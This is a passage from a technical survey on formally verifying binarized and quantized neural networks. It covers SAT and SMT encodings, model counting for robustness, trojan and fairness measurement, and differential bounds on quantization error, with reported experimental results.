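The product of an input and a weight is +1 if the two are equal and −1 if they differ. If *A* of a neuron's *n* inputs agree with their weights, the weighted sum is therefore

$$A - (n - A) = 2A - n$$

The neuron outputs +1 if this sum reaches a threshold, which is the same as requiring a minimum number of agreements.

Most binarized networks also have a batch normalization step before the output, which scales and shifts the sum by real constants learned in training. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, show how these constants disappear. Their example has three inputs, all with weight +1, and outputs +1 if

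$$0.8\,(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2 + 0.37) + 2 \ge 0$$

This simplifies to *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ ≥ −0.87, so 2*A* − 3 ≥ −0.87 and *A* ≥ 1.065. Since *A* is a whole number, the neuron outputs +1 exactly when at least two inputs are +1. A negative scale would turn "at least" into "at most". A device that normalizes in floating point gets the same answer unless the threshold is almost exactly a whole number.

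Now take a neuron with five inputs that outputs +1 if at least three agree, and a starting input with exactly three agreements. Six inputs lie within one flip of it, counting the starting input itself:

| Input | How many | Agreements | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting input | 1 | 3 | +1 |
| One agreeing value flipped | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| One disagreeing value flipped | 2 | 4 | +1 |

Three of the six change the output. Within two flips there are 16 inputs, and six of them change it.

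### Encoding the count for a SAT solver

SAT solvers take clauses, such as "*a* or not *b*", and have no built-in notion of "at least three". Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, supplied it with a known construction, the sequential counter. Let ℓᵢ be true if input *i* agrees with its weight, and let *r*ᵢⱼ be true if at least *j* of the first *i* inputs agree. Then

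$$r_{i,j} \;\Leftrightarrow\; r_{i-1,j} \,\vee\, (\ell_i \wedge r_{i-1,j-1})$$

In words, there are at least *j* agreements so far if there were already *j* before, or if there were *j* − 1 and this input adds one. For a starting input that agrees at positions 1, 3 and 4, the variables are:

| Inputs read | Does the last one agree? | At least 1 | At least 2 | At least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | true | false | false |
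| 2 | no | true | false | false |
| 3 | yes | true | true | false |
| 4 | yes | true | true | true |
| 5 | no | true | true | true |

The bottom right entry is the neuron's output. The output layer works similarly, because whether label *c* scores at least as high as label *j* also depends on how many values agree.

A neuron with *n* inputs and threshold *D* needs *nD* of these extra variables, so the formulas are large. Narodytska and colleagues used networks with four hidden layers, one of 200 neurons and three of 100, and their formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses.

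The experiment used 200 correctly classified images from each of three digit datasets, with a limit of 300 seconds per image. It compared a plain SAT encoding, an integer program, and a search that splits the network after its first block. The split search finds a permitted change to the image and the first block's resulting output, then checks whether the remaining blocks could misclassify that output. If they can't, it identifies the part of the output that prevents misclassification and excludes every other output that shares that part. The table shows the number of images settled.

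| Images | Largest change, grey levels | Integer program | SAT | SAT, split search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain digits | 1 | 130 | 180 | 171 |
| Plain digits | 3 | 148 | 187 | 181 |
| Plain digits | 5 | 165 | 191 | 188 |
| Digits on a photo background | 1 | 143 | 191 | 191 |
| Digits on a photo background | 3 | 67 | 107 | 119 |
| Digits on a photo background | 5 | 70 | 104 | 116 |

For networks with several bits, integer programs usually beat bit-vector formulas. Here the SAT encoding beats the integer program, probably because a one-bit network has no wide arithmetic to slow down a SAT solver. The choice of solver may also matter, since Narodytska and colleagues ran the integer programs on the academic solver SCIP rather than the commercial Gurobi.

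Many of the settled images were not robust. On the photo backgrounds, the plain SAT method proved 138 images robust to changes of 1 grey level, 20 at 3 levels and 3 at 5 levels. The networks first convert every pixel to −1 or +1, so a change of a few grey levels has no effect unless the pixel is near the cutoff. This leaves far fewer distinct inputs to search than there are permitted images.

### Counting constraints inside the solver

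Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, avoided the extra variables by changing the solver. Their solver, MiniSatCS, stores each neuron as a single constraint and keeps count of how many of its inputs agree and disagree. Two rules based on these counts replace thousands of clauses. In the five-input neuron, once three inputs agree, the output must be +1. If the output has to be +1 and two inputs already disagree, the other three must agree.

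On one of the larger digit classifiers tested, MiniSatCS took 0.66 seconds per image on average. The unmodified solver took 226 seconds with sequential counters, and the best of the other solvers took 34 seconds.

Training made an even bigger difference. Setting many weights to zero removes inputs from the constraints, and an earlier method did this to every weight below some cutoff. In convolutional networks, it mostly removed weights from one large fully connected layer and left the first layer with only 16% zeros. Jia and Rinard's method, BinMask, instead gave each weight an on-off switch, learned together with its sign, and spread the zeros much more evenly. For larger networks they also penalized high thresholds, since the output of a neuron with a low threshold is often decided after only a few inputs.

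| Digit classifier | Training | Weights set to zero | Accuracy | Mean solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Cutoff | 81% | 97.59% | 756 s |
| Small | BinMask | 84% | 97.35% | 0.002 s |
| Large | BinMask | 82% | 98.88% | 2,443 s |
| Large | BinMask and threshold penalty | 87% | 96.26% | 0.005 s |

The times are for 40 test images with a limit of one hour each, so those above 700 seconds are underestimates. The small networks had to withstand changes of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the large ones changes of 0.3. The penalty lowered the large network's average threshold from 148 to 2.7 and its accuracy by 2.6 percentage points.

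Jia and Rinard then compared their networks with real-valued ones of the same layout, using published results for the latter. For the small layout, on the full test sets:

| Images and largest change | Binarized: accuracy | Binarized: proved robust | Time | Real-valued: accuracy | Real-valued: proved robust | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 97.4% | 89.3% | 0.02 s | 98.7% | 94.3% | 5.5 s |
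| Digits, 0.3 | 94.3% | 66.4% | 0.01 s | 97.3% | 80.7% | 7.1 s |
| Photographs, 2/255 | 46.6% | 26.1% | 0.03 s | 61.1% | 45.9% | 66 s |
| Photographs, 8/255 | 37.8% | 18.9% | 0.03 s | 40.5% | 20.3% | 61 s |

"Proved robust" is the share of all test images that the network labels correctly under every permitted change. Verification was hundreds or thousands of times faster, although the published times came from other hardware. Jia and Rinard call the robustness comparable in most cases, which seems generous for this layout because the binarized network is 14 to 20 points behind in two of the four rows. Their large layout did better, reaching 77.6% on digits with changes of 0.3, compared with 59.6% for its real-valued counterpart, whose verifier timed out on 24% of the images.

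Some of the speed and robustness comes from rounding the inputs coarsely. The digit classifiers round brightness to multiples of 0.61, which leaves at most three levels, so a black pixel brightened by 0.3 still rounds to black. The proofs are valid because this rounding is part of the network.

The results also show how much a gradient attack can miss on such networks. On the small classifier with changes of 0.3, 80.7% of images withstood the attack, but the exact verifier could confirm only 66.4% as robust.

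### Networks that are only partly binarized

Designers often keep some layers in higher precision to protect accuracy, and a purely Boolean encoding cannot represent those layers. Amir, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks*, therefore added the sign function to Marabou, the verifier for real-valued networks that EQV uses for its bounds. Marabou treats *f* = sign(*b*) as a choice between two linear cases:

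$$b \ge 0,\; f = 1 \qquad\text{or}\qquad b \le -\epsilon,\; f = -1$$

The small margin ε plays the same role as the rounding margin in integer programs. If it is too large, the verifier misses inputs that put *b* between −ε and 0.

Every choice can double the work, so the order of the choices matters. Amir and colleagues split first on neurons in early layers whose possible values extend about equally far above and below zero. With this strategy, Marabou settled 458 of 500 robustness questions on a fully binarized digit classifier with 90% accuracy, within 5,000 seconds each on eight cores. With its usual strategy, which divides the ranges of the pixels, it settled 218. Not all the questions were demanding, since half of them let each pixel change by 1 or more on images whose brightness runs from 0 to 1.

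The second test used an XNOR-Net, which mixes binarized and ordinary layers. The network was small and labelled only 71% of clothing images correctly. Marabou settled 203 of 300 verification queries within two hours each. Solving time averaged 9 seconds for the 138 proofs and 22 minutes for the 65 counterexamples.

These proofs are about real arithmetic, which is a more serious limitation here than for ReLU networks. A tiny rounding error stays tiny after a ReLU, but it can change a sign function's output from −1 to +1 if the sum before the function is close to zero.

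### From one bad input to a count

It has become fairly easy to check whether a small binarized network has a bad input, and usually it does. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran a new solver on 960 robustness problems. It settled each one within 75 seconds, and a bad input existed in 835 of them. This kind of check does not show whether a network has one bad input or a million.

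Model counting means finding the number of assignments that satisfy a formula. If the formula describes a network and a violated property, each solution is an input that fails. An exact counter returns the true number, *N*. An approximate counter returns an estimate *c* with the guarantee

$$\Pr\left[\frac{N}{1+\varepsilon} \le c \le (1+\varepsilon)\,N\right] \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here ε is the permitted error, not a change to the input. Baluta and colleagues used ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, so if 900 inputs fail, the estimate has at least an 80% probability of lying between 500 and 1,620.

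Most of this work uses the approximate counter ApproxMC, which repeatedly cuts the set of solutions roughly in half. For each cut, it picks a random subset of the input bits and adds the condition that an odd number of them be 1 (or an even number, again at random). It stops when few enough solutions remain for a SAT solver to list them all. If 14 are left after six conditions, the estimate is 14 × 2⁶ = 896. The random conditions may keep too many or too few solutions, so the counter repeats the process and takes the median estimate.

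The encoding must also preserve the number of solutions, which ordinary SAT encodings need not do. Baluta and colleagues give the example of the constraint *x*₁ + *x*₃ ≥ 2, whose only solution sets both variables to 1. A standard encoding adds two helper variables and leaves one of them free to be 0 or 1. The resulting formula is satisfiable exactly when the original is, but it has two solutions, and such errors would multiply across thousands of neurons.

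They solve this by counting only the different assignments to the original variables and ignoring the helpers. This gives the right number if every solution of the original extends to at least one solution of the encoding, and every solution of the encoding contains a solution of the original. They prove that both conditions hold for their encoding of a whole binarized network.

A feature with five categories takes three bits, which leaves three of the eight bit patterns unused. The formula must exclude these patterns, or the count will include inputs that don't correspond to any possible person.

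### Robustness, trojans and fairness

Baluta and colleagues built their tool, NPAQ, for networks with one to three hidden layers and 6,280 to 51,410 parameters. It completed 97.1% of 1,056 counts, each within 24 hours on one processor core.

The robustness experiments used digit images shrunk to 10 by 10 black-and-white pixels and counted how many ways of flipping a few pixels change the label. The table gives the share of these flips that change the label, averaged over 30 test images.

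| Hidden neurons | Accuracy | Up to 2 flips | Exactly 3 | Exactly 4 | Exactly 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 11.1% | 16.5% | 17.5% | 22.3% |
| 50 + 20 | 79% | 15.6% | 21.7% | 23.7% | 27.9% |
| 100 + 50 | 80% | 10.3% | 14.9% | 16.3% | 24.0% |
| 200 + 100 + 100 | 88% | 13.2% | 16.0% | 21.2% | 38.7% |

The most accurate network appears to be the most fragile at five flips, but 17 of its 30 counts timed out, so its average covers only 13 images.

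Baluta and colleagues also used the counts to test two forms of adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. In 11 of 16 comparisons, the network trained this way had more bad inputs within two flips than the original. They take this as confirmation of an earlier suggestion that plain binarized networks are more robust. The counts are too imprecise to support that, because all but one of the 16 differences are smaller than a factor of 1.8, the error the guarantee permits in a single count. Trying every image would have been better, since only 5,051 images lie within two flips of a given image. For networks this small, an ordinary computer could even try the 75 million images at exactly five flips.

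Enumeration is hopeless for the other two applications, where the inputs have 96 and 66 free bits. A trojan attack trains a network to give a chosen label to any image that carries a small trigger pattern. Researchers usually measure its success by adding the trigger to test images. NPAQ instead estimated the share of all possible images with the trigger that get the chosen label, and the two measures can differ enormously:

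| Hidden neurons | Chosen label | Test images with trigger | All possible images with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 74.2% | 70.3% |
| 100 | 9 | 77.7% | 0.19% |
| 200 + 100 + 100 | 4 | 82.5% | 0.82% |
| 200 + 100 + 100 | 5 | 12.0% | 25.4% |

Baluta and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use the count to choose the best version of a trojaned network. But nearly all possible images look like random noise, and an attacker wants the network to mislabel real ones. The network in the second row is a success for that purpose, despite its count of 0.19%.

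To measure fairness, they trained a network on census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For each of three attributes, they counted the combinations of the other features for which changing that attribute alone raises the prediction from the lower class to the higher one. There were about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ such combinations for gender, about three times as many as for race (4.6 × 10¹⁷) and 15 times as many as for marital status (9.6 × 10¹⁶).

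Tightening ε from 0.8 to 0.1 changed the estimates by less than 10% but increased the time for the gender query from 16 minutes to over three hours. The looser setting seems to have been much more accurate than guaranteed, at least on these three formulas.

### Exact counts from decision diagrams

A decision diagram gives exact counts by merging cases that no longer differ. Suppose a program reads the inputs of the five-input neuron one at a time. To decide the output, it only has to remember how many have agreed so far, not which ones. Working backwards from the end, it can compute how many ways of choosing the remaining inputs lead to an output of +1:

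| Inputs read | 0 agreements | 1 agreement | 2 agreements | 3 agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 | |
| 1 | 5 | 11 | | |
| 0 | 16 | | | |

Each entry is the sum of two entries in the row above. The one in the same column covers the cases where the next input disagrees, and the one to its right covers the cases where it agrees. The last row shows that 16 of the 32 possible inputs give +1. For a neuron with 100 inputs, a table of a few thousand entries replaces 2¹⁰⁰ cases.

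BDD4BNN, published in 2021 and sharing several authors with *QVIP*, builds diagrams of this kind for whole binarized networks. Once a diagram exists, many questions about the same inputs are quick to answer, and the counts are exact, with no ε or δ. Building the diagram is difficult because a diagram for two neurons that read the same inputs has to represent both totals at once, and for a whole layer the number of combinations can grow exponentially.

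### Faster counters

Yang and colleagues brought the idea behind MiniSatCS to approximate counting. Their solver stores each neuron as one constraint and also handles the random odd-or-even conditions directly. They compared it with other counters on 960 of NPAQ's robustness problems, with a limit of 5,000 seconds each:

| Counter | Type | Problems completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ganak | exact, clauses | 424 |
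| ApproxMC | approximate, clauses | 770 |
| ApproxMC-PB | approximate, linear constraints over 0-1 variables | 816 |
| ApproxMC-BNN | approximate, whole neurons | 868 |

A fifth tool, the exact counter PBCount, completed none. Counting is harder than finding a single bad input, which the same solver did for all 960 problems within 75 seconds. No problem in this set has more than about 75 million inputs, so the results are better evidence of the counters' relative speed than of an advantage over trying every input.

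### Networks with more than one bit

Model counting is also defined for multi-bit networks. For example, the multi-bit, two-input neuron from the earlier sections violated its requirement of at least 0.8 on two of its nine permitted inputs, so its count is two. For larger networks, bit-blasting produces a Boolean formula, and an approximate counter estimates how many different assignments to the input bits can satisfy it. Downing and colleagues study this problem in *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*.

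Counting would probably take much more computation for multi-bit networks than for one-bit networks. A single count takes many solver calls, and the random conditions make each formula harder to solve. Even with the improved bit-vector encoding, the solver often timed out before giving a single answer for the 6-bit digit classifier when larger changes were permitted. There are also far more inputs, since changing each of 784 pixels by at most one grey level gives about 2¹²⁴³ images, compared with 2⁹⁶ inputs in the trojan experiment.

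### Counting compared with random sampling

Running the network on random inputs takes much less computation to estimate the share that fail. This works for any network and any arithmetic, because it only requires running the program. If 20% of inputs fail, 1,000 samples give an estimate that is usually within 2.5 percentage points, which is much tighter than a factor of 1.8. Every share in NPAQ's robustness and trojan results is above 0.1%, so 100,000 samples would have estimated all of them well, probably in seconds.

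Sampling works poorly when failures are very rare. If a million random inputs all pass, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in a million fail. The 2⁹⁶ images of the trojan experiment could then still include more than 10²³ failures. If one input in a billion fails, a tester needs about a billion samples to see even one failure. Baluta and colleagues give this as their reason for counting, and they found that NPAQ's running time did not depend much on how many inputs failed. It would be sensible to sample first and start a counter only if the samples contain few failures or none.

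The results from both methods apply to a particular distribution of inputs. NPAQ gives every input the same weight, which suits random bit errors but not photographs or census records. The fairness counts, for example, include combinations of age, education and occupation that no real person has. Baluta and colleagues mention weighted counting, which gives likely inputs more weight, as future work. It would require specifying how likely each input is, which is an unsolved problem for natural images.

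Even with the right weights, a small count of failing inputs does not protect against an attacker, who needs only one and searches for it. A count is more useful for estimating how often a device will fail by accident, or for comparing two versions of a network. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) applies the same idea to compression by bounding the share of inputs on which a compressed network stays close to its original.

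## Bounding the gap between a network and its quantized version

Developers usually quantize a network that they have already tested, and perhaps partly verified. Instead of verifying the quantized network from scratch, they can try to prove that it stays close to the original and then carry the earlier results over. This is called differential verification. For an original network *N*, its quantized version *Q* and a set *R* of inputs, the number ε is a *quantization error bound* if

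$$|Q_i(x) - N_i(x)| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for every output } i \text{ and every } x \in R$$

where *Q*ᵢ(*x*) is the real value that the stored output represents.

### When a bound preserves the label

Suppose the original network gives label *c* a score of 4.1 and the next-highest label 3.2, a margin of 0.9. If quantization changes each score by less than 0.4, the margin shrinks by less than 0.8 and *c* still has the highest score. With a bound of 0.5, the margin could shrink by almost 1, so the other label might score higher.

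Requiring a margin of 2ε is often too cautious. The same rounding errors feed into both scores and may push them in the same direction, which leaves the margin almost unchanged. It is better to bound the change in the score difference directly. Label *c* survives on all of *R* if, for every rival *j*,

$$\min_{x \in R}\big(N_c - N_j\big) \;>\; \max_{x \in R}\big|(Q_c - Q_j) - (N_c - N_j)\big|$$

A verifier for real-valued networks can bound the left side, and a differential verifier can bound the right side. A tool that handles only single outputs can still work if one adds an output equal to the winner's score minus the rival's.

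An error bound alone shows that *Q*'s outputs stay close to *N*'s, not that *N* is safe. If *N* mislabels a stop sign or contains a backdoor, a close approximation of it will probably do the same.

Bounding only the winning label's score does not guarantee that *Q* predicts the same label either. In the example, *Q* could leave the score of *c* at 4.1 and raise the rival's to 4.5. *QEBVerif*, the main tool for this problem, checks only the predicted label's score in its experiments with classifiers, so those experiments measure how well it can bound errors but not how many labels it can prove unchanged.

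### Why subtracting two ranges is wasteful

Subtracting the quantized network's output range from the original's can give a much wider error bound than necessary, because it ignores that both networks receive the same input. Suppose the original neuron computes 0.3*x*, quantization rounds the weight to 0.25, and *x* lies between 0 and 10. The output ranges are [0, 3] and [0, 2.5], and subtracting them gives [−2.5, 3]. An error of −2.5 would require the original neuron to output 0 while the quantized neuron outputs 2.5, which is impossible for the same *x*. The actual difference is 0.05*x*, which lies in [0, 0.5], a range 11 times narrower.

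Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, showed how badly this affects whole networks. They tried to prove with two existing verifiers that a pair of identical networks always produces the same outputs. ReluVal ran for several hours without finding a proof, and DeepPoly cannot find one however long it runs. Their own tool found one in less than a second.

ReluDiff goes through both networks together, one layer at a time, and keeps a range for the difference between each pair of matching neurons. Let *x* and *w* be an input and its weight in the original, and *x*′ and *w*′ their counterparts in the other network. Then

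$$w'x' - wx \;=\; w'(x' - x) \;+\; (w' - w)\,x$$

The first term is the error from earlier layers, scaled by the weight. The second is the new error from changing the weight. For identical networks both terms are zero in every layer, which is why the test above was so easy for ReluDiff.

A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so the difference after it is at most as large as the difference *d* before it. The exact rule depends on whether each neuron is always on (positive), always off, or possibly either. Here *n* and *n*′ are the two values before the ReLU:

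| Original neuron | Other neuron | Difference after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| always off | always off | 0 |
| always on | always on | d |
| always off | always on | n′ |
| always on | either | max(−n, d) |
| either | always on | min(n′, d) |

For example, let *n* lie in [1, 3] and *d* in [−2, 0.1]. The other neuron's value then lies in [−1, 3.1], or [0, 3.1] after the ReLU. Subtracting the ranges would bound the difference after the ReLU by [−3, 2.1], while the fourth rule gives the tighter bound [−2, 0.1].

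If the final bound is still too loose, ReluDiff splits the range of one input in half and analyses each half separately. It chooses the input with the largest effect on the difference between the two networks' outputs, taking the width of its range into account, which may not be the input with the most influence on either network. In one of the paper's examples, a tool for single networks would split *x*₁ because it has the larger effect on the output, while ReluDiff splits *x*₂ because the two networks differ most in how they respond to it.

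Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 networks for collision avoidance (ACAS Xu), digit recognition and activity recognition. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 error bounds within 30 minutes each, whereas ReluVal proved 413 and DeepPoly 322. To check one property on 42 ACAS Xu networks, ReluDiff took 47 seconds in total and ReluVal took more than six hours. For the largest digit classifier, which had four layers of 1,024 neurons, ReluDiff proved only 22 of 100 bounds when every pixel could change by up to 3 grey levels.

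ReluDiff's bounds do not apply to an integer network. The second network in each pair had its weights reduced from 32-bit to 16-bit floating point, but ReluDiff treats both networks as real-valued functions and has no rule for rounding a neuron's output or clamping it at an upper limit.

### Adding rounding and clamping

*QEBVerif*, by Zhang, Song and Sun, adds both. It models the quantized network bit-precisely, in fixed-point arithmetic with rounding to the nearest value, and treats the original as real-valued. Before the activation function, the difference at a neuron lies within

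$$\sum_i \big[\,w'_i\,\delta_i + (w'_i - w_i)\,x_i\,\big] + (b' - b) \;\pm\; 2^{-F-1}$$

where δᵢ is the difference at input *i*, *b* and *b*′ are the biases, and the last term is half a step in a format with *F* fractional bits.

The paper works through a small network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. The stored inputs range from 6 to 12 and from 3 to 9. The quantized network reads them as multiples of 1/16, while the original divides them by 15 to normalize them, so the inputs already differ slightly. The first hidden neuron has weights 1.2 and −0.2, which become 1.25 and −0.25. The difference at this neuron adds up as follows:

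| Source | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in the first input | −0.0625 | −0.0313 |
| Difference in the second input | 0.0031 | 0.0094 |
| Rounding of the first weight | 0.0200 | 0.0400 |
| Rounding of the second weight | −0.0300 | −0.0100 |
| Rounding of the result | −0.1250 | 0.1250 |
| Total | −0.1944 | 0.1331 |

Rounding the result accounts for about three quarters of the width. ReluDiff would leave this part out.

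Carrying the difference bounds through to the output gives a difference between −0.245 and 0.118. Subtracting the two networks' output ranges, computed from the same hidden ranges, gives [−0.354, 0.330], which is almost twice as wide. Trying all 49 possible stored inputs shows that the true difference lies between about −0.152 and 0.002. Even the first bound is more than twice as wide as this true range, because it adds up worst cases that never occur together.

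The half step in the formula depends on how the device rounds. A device that rescales with a right shift always rounds down, so its error can approach a full step. The double rounding described earlier can produce an error of three quarters of a step. The bound is unsound for such devices unless the half-step term is made larger.

Clamping adds cases because a neuron may also reach its upper limit. A ReLU neuron has three possible patterns and a clamped neuron has six, so QEBVerif needs rules for 18 combinations. The upper limit can also increase the difference between the original neuron and the quantized one, which a ReLU cannot do. If the original neuron outputs 5 and the quantized one is capped at 3.75, the difference is at least 1.25 however finely the device rounds.

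### Keeping the inputs as symbols

The interval rules do not track how neurons depend on each other. A second variant of QEBVerif bounds every neuron from above and below by linear expressions in the inputs, and subtracts those expressions. If the neurons are again 0.3*x* and 0.25*x*, and the device rounds the second result to the nearest quarter, the quantized output lies between 0.25*x* − 0.125 and 0.25*x* + 0.125. Subtracting the original 0.3*x* leaves a difference between −0.05*x* − 0.125 and −0.05*x* + 0.125, so on [0, 10] the range is [−0.625, 0.125]. In a deep network, terms from many layers can cancel in this way.

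The next table shows how many error bounds, out of 150 per network, each variant proved for 8-bit digit classifiers. Each pixel could change by up to 3 grey levels.

| Hidden layers | Subtracting ranges | Interval rules | Symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 64 | 135 | 136 |
| 2 × 100 | 0 | 66 | 108 |
| 3 × 100 | 0 | 0 | 86 |
| 2 × 512 | 1 | 50 | 128 |
| 4 × 1,024 | 0 | 0 | 27 |

The symbolic variant took about 1 second per problem on the smallest network and 4.5 minutes on the largest. Depth seems to matter more than width, since the bounds were easier to prove for two layers of 512 neurons than for three layers of 100.

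The bounds to be proved on the score were 1, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Paulsen and colleagues report that the scores of their digit classifiers typically lie between −10 and 10. If the scores here are on a similar scale, a bound of 8 would guarantee an unchanged label for very few inputs.

On an ACAS Xu network, with inputs allowed to change by up to 3 steps, the symbolic variant was the best choice at most bit widths and the worst at 4 bits:

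| Bits | Subtracting ranges, of 25 | Interval rules, of 25 | Symbolic, of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

At 4 bits the rounding term is 0.125, 64 times larger than at 10 bits, and six hidden layers magnify it. A separately computed range for a quantized neuron is less affected, because the clamp keeps it between 0 and 3.75.

### Settling the remaining cases exactly

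If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, QEBVerif solves a mixed-integer program that encodes both networks with the same input and requires their outputs to differ by at least ε. If the program has no solution, ε is a valid error bound. Any solution gives an input on which the outputs differ by at least ε.

Linear constraints cannot contain an absolute value, so the program uses a variable η = max(*d*, 0), which it encodes with a 0-1 variable, as it would a ReLU. The absolute value of *d* is then 2η − *d*. For example, if *d* = −3, then η = 0 and |*d*| = 3.

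QEBVerif also adds the ranges it has already found for the differences between hidden neurons. They are logically redundant, but they can help the solver exclude impossible cases early. The tests covered 4- to 10-bit versions of one ACAS Xu network and the four smaller digit classifiers, about 2,700 problems in all, with an hour and up to 24 threads per problem:

| Method | Problems settled |
|---|---|
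| Symbolic bounds only | 60.2% |
| Bounds, then integer program | 85.7% |
| The same, with the difference ranges added | 88.6% |

With the difference ranges, the solver settled 79 more problems overall, although it ran slower on some. The tests of the integer program left out the classifier with four layers of 1,024 neurons to save time and computing resources. An integer program for two networks is larger than one for the quantized network alone, so this last step has the same difficulty with size as the exact verifiers described earlier.

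### Zonotopes

Debbas and colleagues use a different kind of region, the zonotope, which represents each neuron's value as a centre plus multiples of *noise terms*, unknown numbers between −1 and 1. For example, a neuron with values from 3 to 5 could be written as 4 + *e*₁. If a second neuron always has the same value as the first, it is also 4 + *e*₁, and subtracting the two gives exactly 0, whereas interval arithmetic gave [−2, 2] in the earlier example.

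Weighted sums only change the coefficients, so zonotopes represent them exactly. Rounding and clamping need an approximation. One could handle them one after the other, but each step would add a noise term and some slack. Debbas and colleagues instead enclose the combined staircase in a single sloping strip:

$$y = \lambda x + \mu + \beta\,e_{\text{new}}$$

The slope λ, the offset μ and the half-width β depend on the range [*l*, *u*] of the value before rounding. With a cap of *C*, the rules are:

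| Range before rounding | Enclosure |
|---|---|
| entirely below −1/2 | the constant 0 |
| entirely above C + 1/2 | the constant C |
| between these limits, always rounding to the same integer | that integer |
| between these limits, rounding to several integers | x ± 1/2 |
| crossing only one of the limits (two cases) | a strip with a slope below 1 |
| crossing both limits | a strip with a slope below 1 |

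Suppose the value lies between −4.5 and 4 and the cap is far away. The highest possible output is 4, and the rule for crossing the lower limit gives

$$\lambda = \frac{4}{4 + 4.5 - 0.5} = 0.5, \qquad \mu = 1, \qquad \beta = 1.25$$

At *x* = 3.5 the strip runs from 1.5 to 4, which includes both 3 and 4, so it is valid whichever way the device rounds the tie. Rounding first and then applying the usual zonotope rule for a ReLU would give a total half-width of about 1.42 and two new noise terms. Debbas and colleagues prove that their strips are as narrow as possible.

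The strip still contains impossible values. At *x* = −4.5 it runs from −2.5 to 0, although the output cannot be negative. The *constrained* form of the method adds the inequalities 0 ≤ *y* ≤ 4 and, at the end, solves two linear programs per output to find the lowest and highest possible difference. If a linear program takes more than 2 seconds, the tool uses the plain zonotope's bound, which is looser but still sound.

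The comparison with QEBVerif's symbolic variant used ten ACAS Xu networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits, all around the same input. The table gives the average width of the bounds:

| Largest input change, steps of 1/256 | Plain zonotope | Constrained zonotope | QEBVerif, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 19 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
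| 26 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

At the two smallest radii, the constrained form produced bounds roughly 70% to 85% narrower than QEBVerif's and took 65% to 80% less time. At larger radii, QEBVerif's bounds were tighter. The plain form took about 2 milliseconds on average, which is nearly 300 times faster than QEBVerif.

The averages do not show how strongly the results depend on precision. At a radius of 6, the constrained form's average width was 5.1 at 6 bits, compared with 34.3 for QEBVerif, but at 10 bits QEBVerif was slightly better, at 2.8 to the constrained form's 3.7.

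Few of these bounds would be useful in practice. According to Paulsen and colleagues, ACAS Xu scores lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so even an average width of 1.4 is larger than the whole range. At a radius of 19, the zonotope bounds changed by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, although the true quantization error must have shrunk considerably. The bounds at this radius therefore mostly reflect the method's imprecision.

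One likely reason is that Debbas and colleagues analyse the two networks separately, with separate noise terms, and subtract only at the end. For 0.3*x* and 0.25*x* on [0, 10], the zonotopes would be 1.5 + 1.5*e*₁ and 1.25 + 1.25*e*₂. Their difference is 0.25 ± 2.75, or [−2.5, 3], which is as loose as subtracting the ranges directly. The noise terms preserve relationships only within each network. They also tried sharing the noise terms for the inputs, but the average width hardly changed (361.2 compared with 361.1). This suggests that the hidden-layer terms, which remained separate, matter more.

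Like QEBVerif, the zonotope method models the quantized network with the device's rounding and clamping, and the original network as real-valued. It lacks QEBVerif's exact fallback step, so it can prove an error bound but cannot refute one.

### Equivalence within a tolerance

Some researchers call the same goal equivalence, meaning that two networks agree up to a stated tolerance. Li and colleagues mention a 2024 method by Huang, Yang and colleagues that checks this kind of equivalence between a quantized network and its floating-point original. The method splits each problem into parts and solves them in parallel on a computing cluster, because a single mixed-integer program scales badly. Mixed-integer programs normally model the original network's arithmetic as exact, so "floating-point" here probably means real-valued.

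Teuber and colleagues proposed another version in 2025, called equivalence verification with confidence. Debbas and colleagues cite it for its differential zonotopes, which directly track the relationship between two networks, information that their own method loses. They do not report that it models integer rounding, so we cannot assume it gives a bit-precise result for a quantized network.

### Allowing rare differences

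An error bound has to cover the worst input, however unusual. In SimCert, Li and colleagues relax this and require only that at least a share γ of the inputs in a region satisfy

$$|N(x) - Q(x)| \le \varepsilon$$

The confidence level γ is the proportion of inputs on which the two networks must differ by at most ε, not a degree of trust in the proof. For γ = 0.9999, they may differ by more than ε on one input in 10,000.

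SimCert starts like ReluDiff, by following the difference through both networks, and arrives at two linear expressions in the inputs that enclose it. It then treats the inputs as independent random numbers. The mean and variance of a linear expression are easy to calculate, and Bernstein's inequality turns them into a limit on how often the expression strays far from its mean. If *Z* has variance σ² and never lies more than *M* from its mean, then

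$$\Pr\big(Z - \mathrm{E}[Z] \ge t\big) \;\le\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{t^2}{2\sigma^2 + 2Mt/3}\right)$$

An older method, PROVEN, uses Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the variance. Compression errors tend to vary little, so Bernstein's inequality usually gives a better guarantee.

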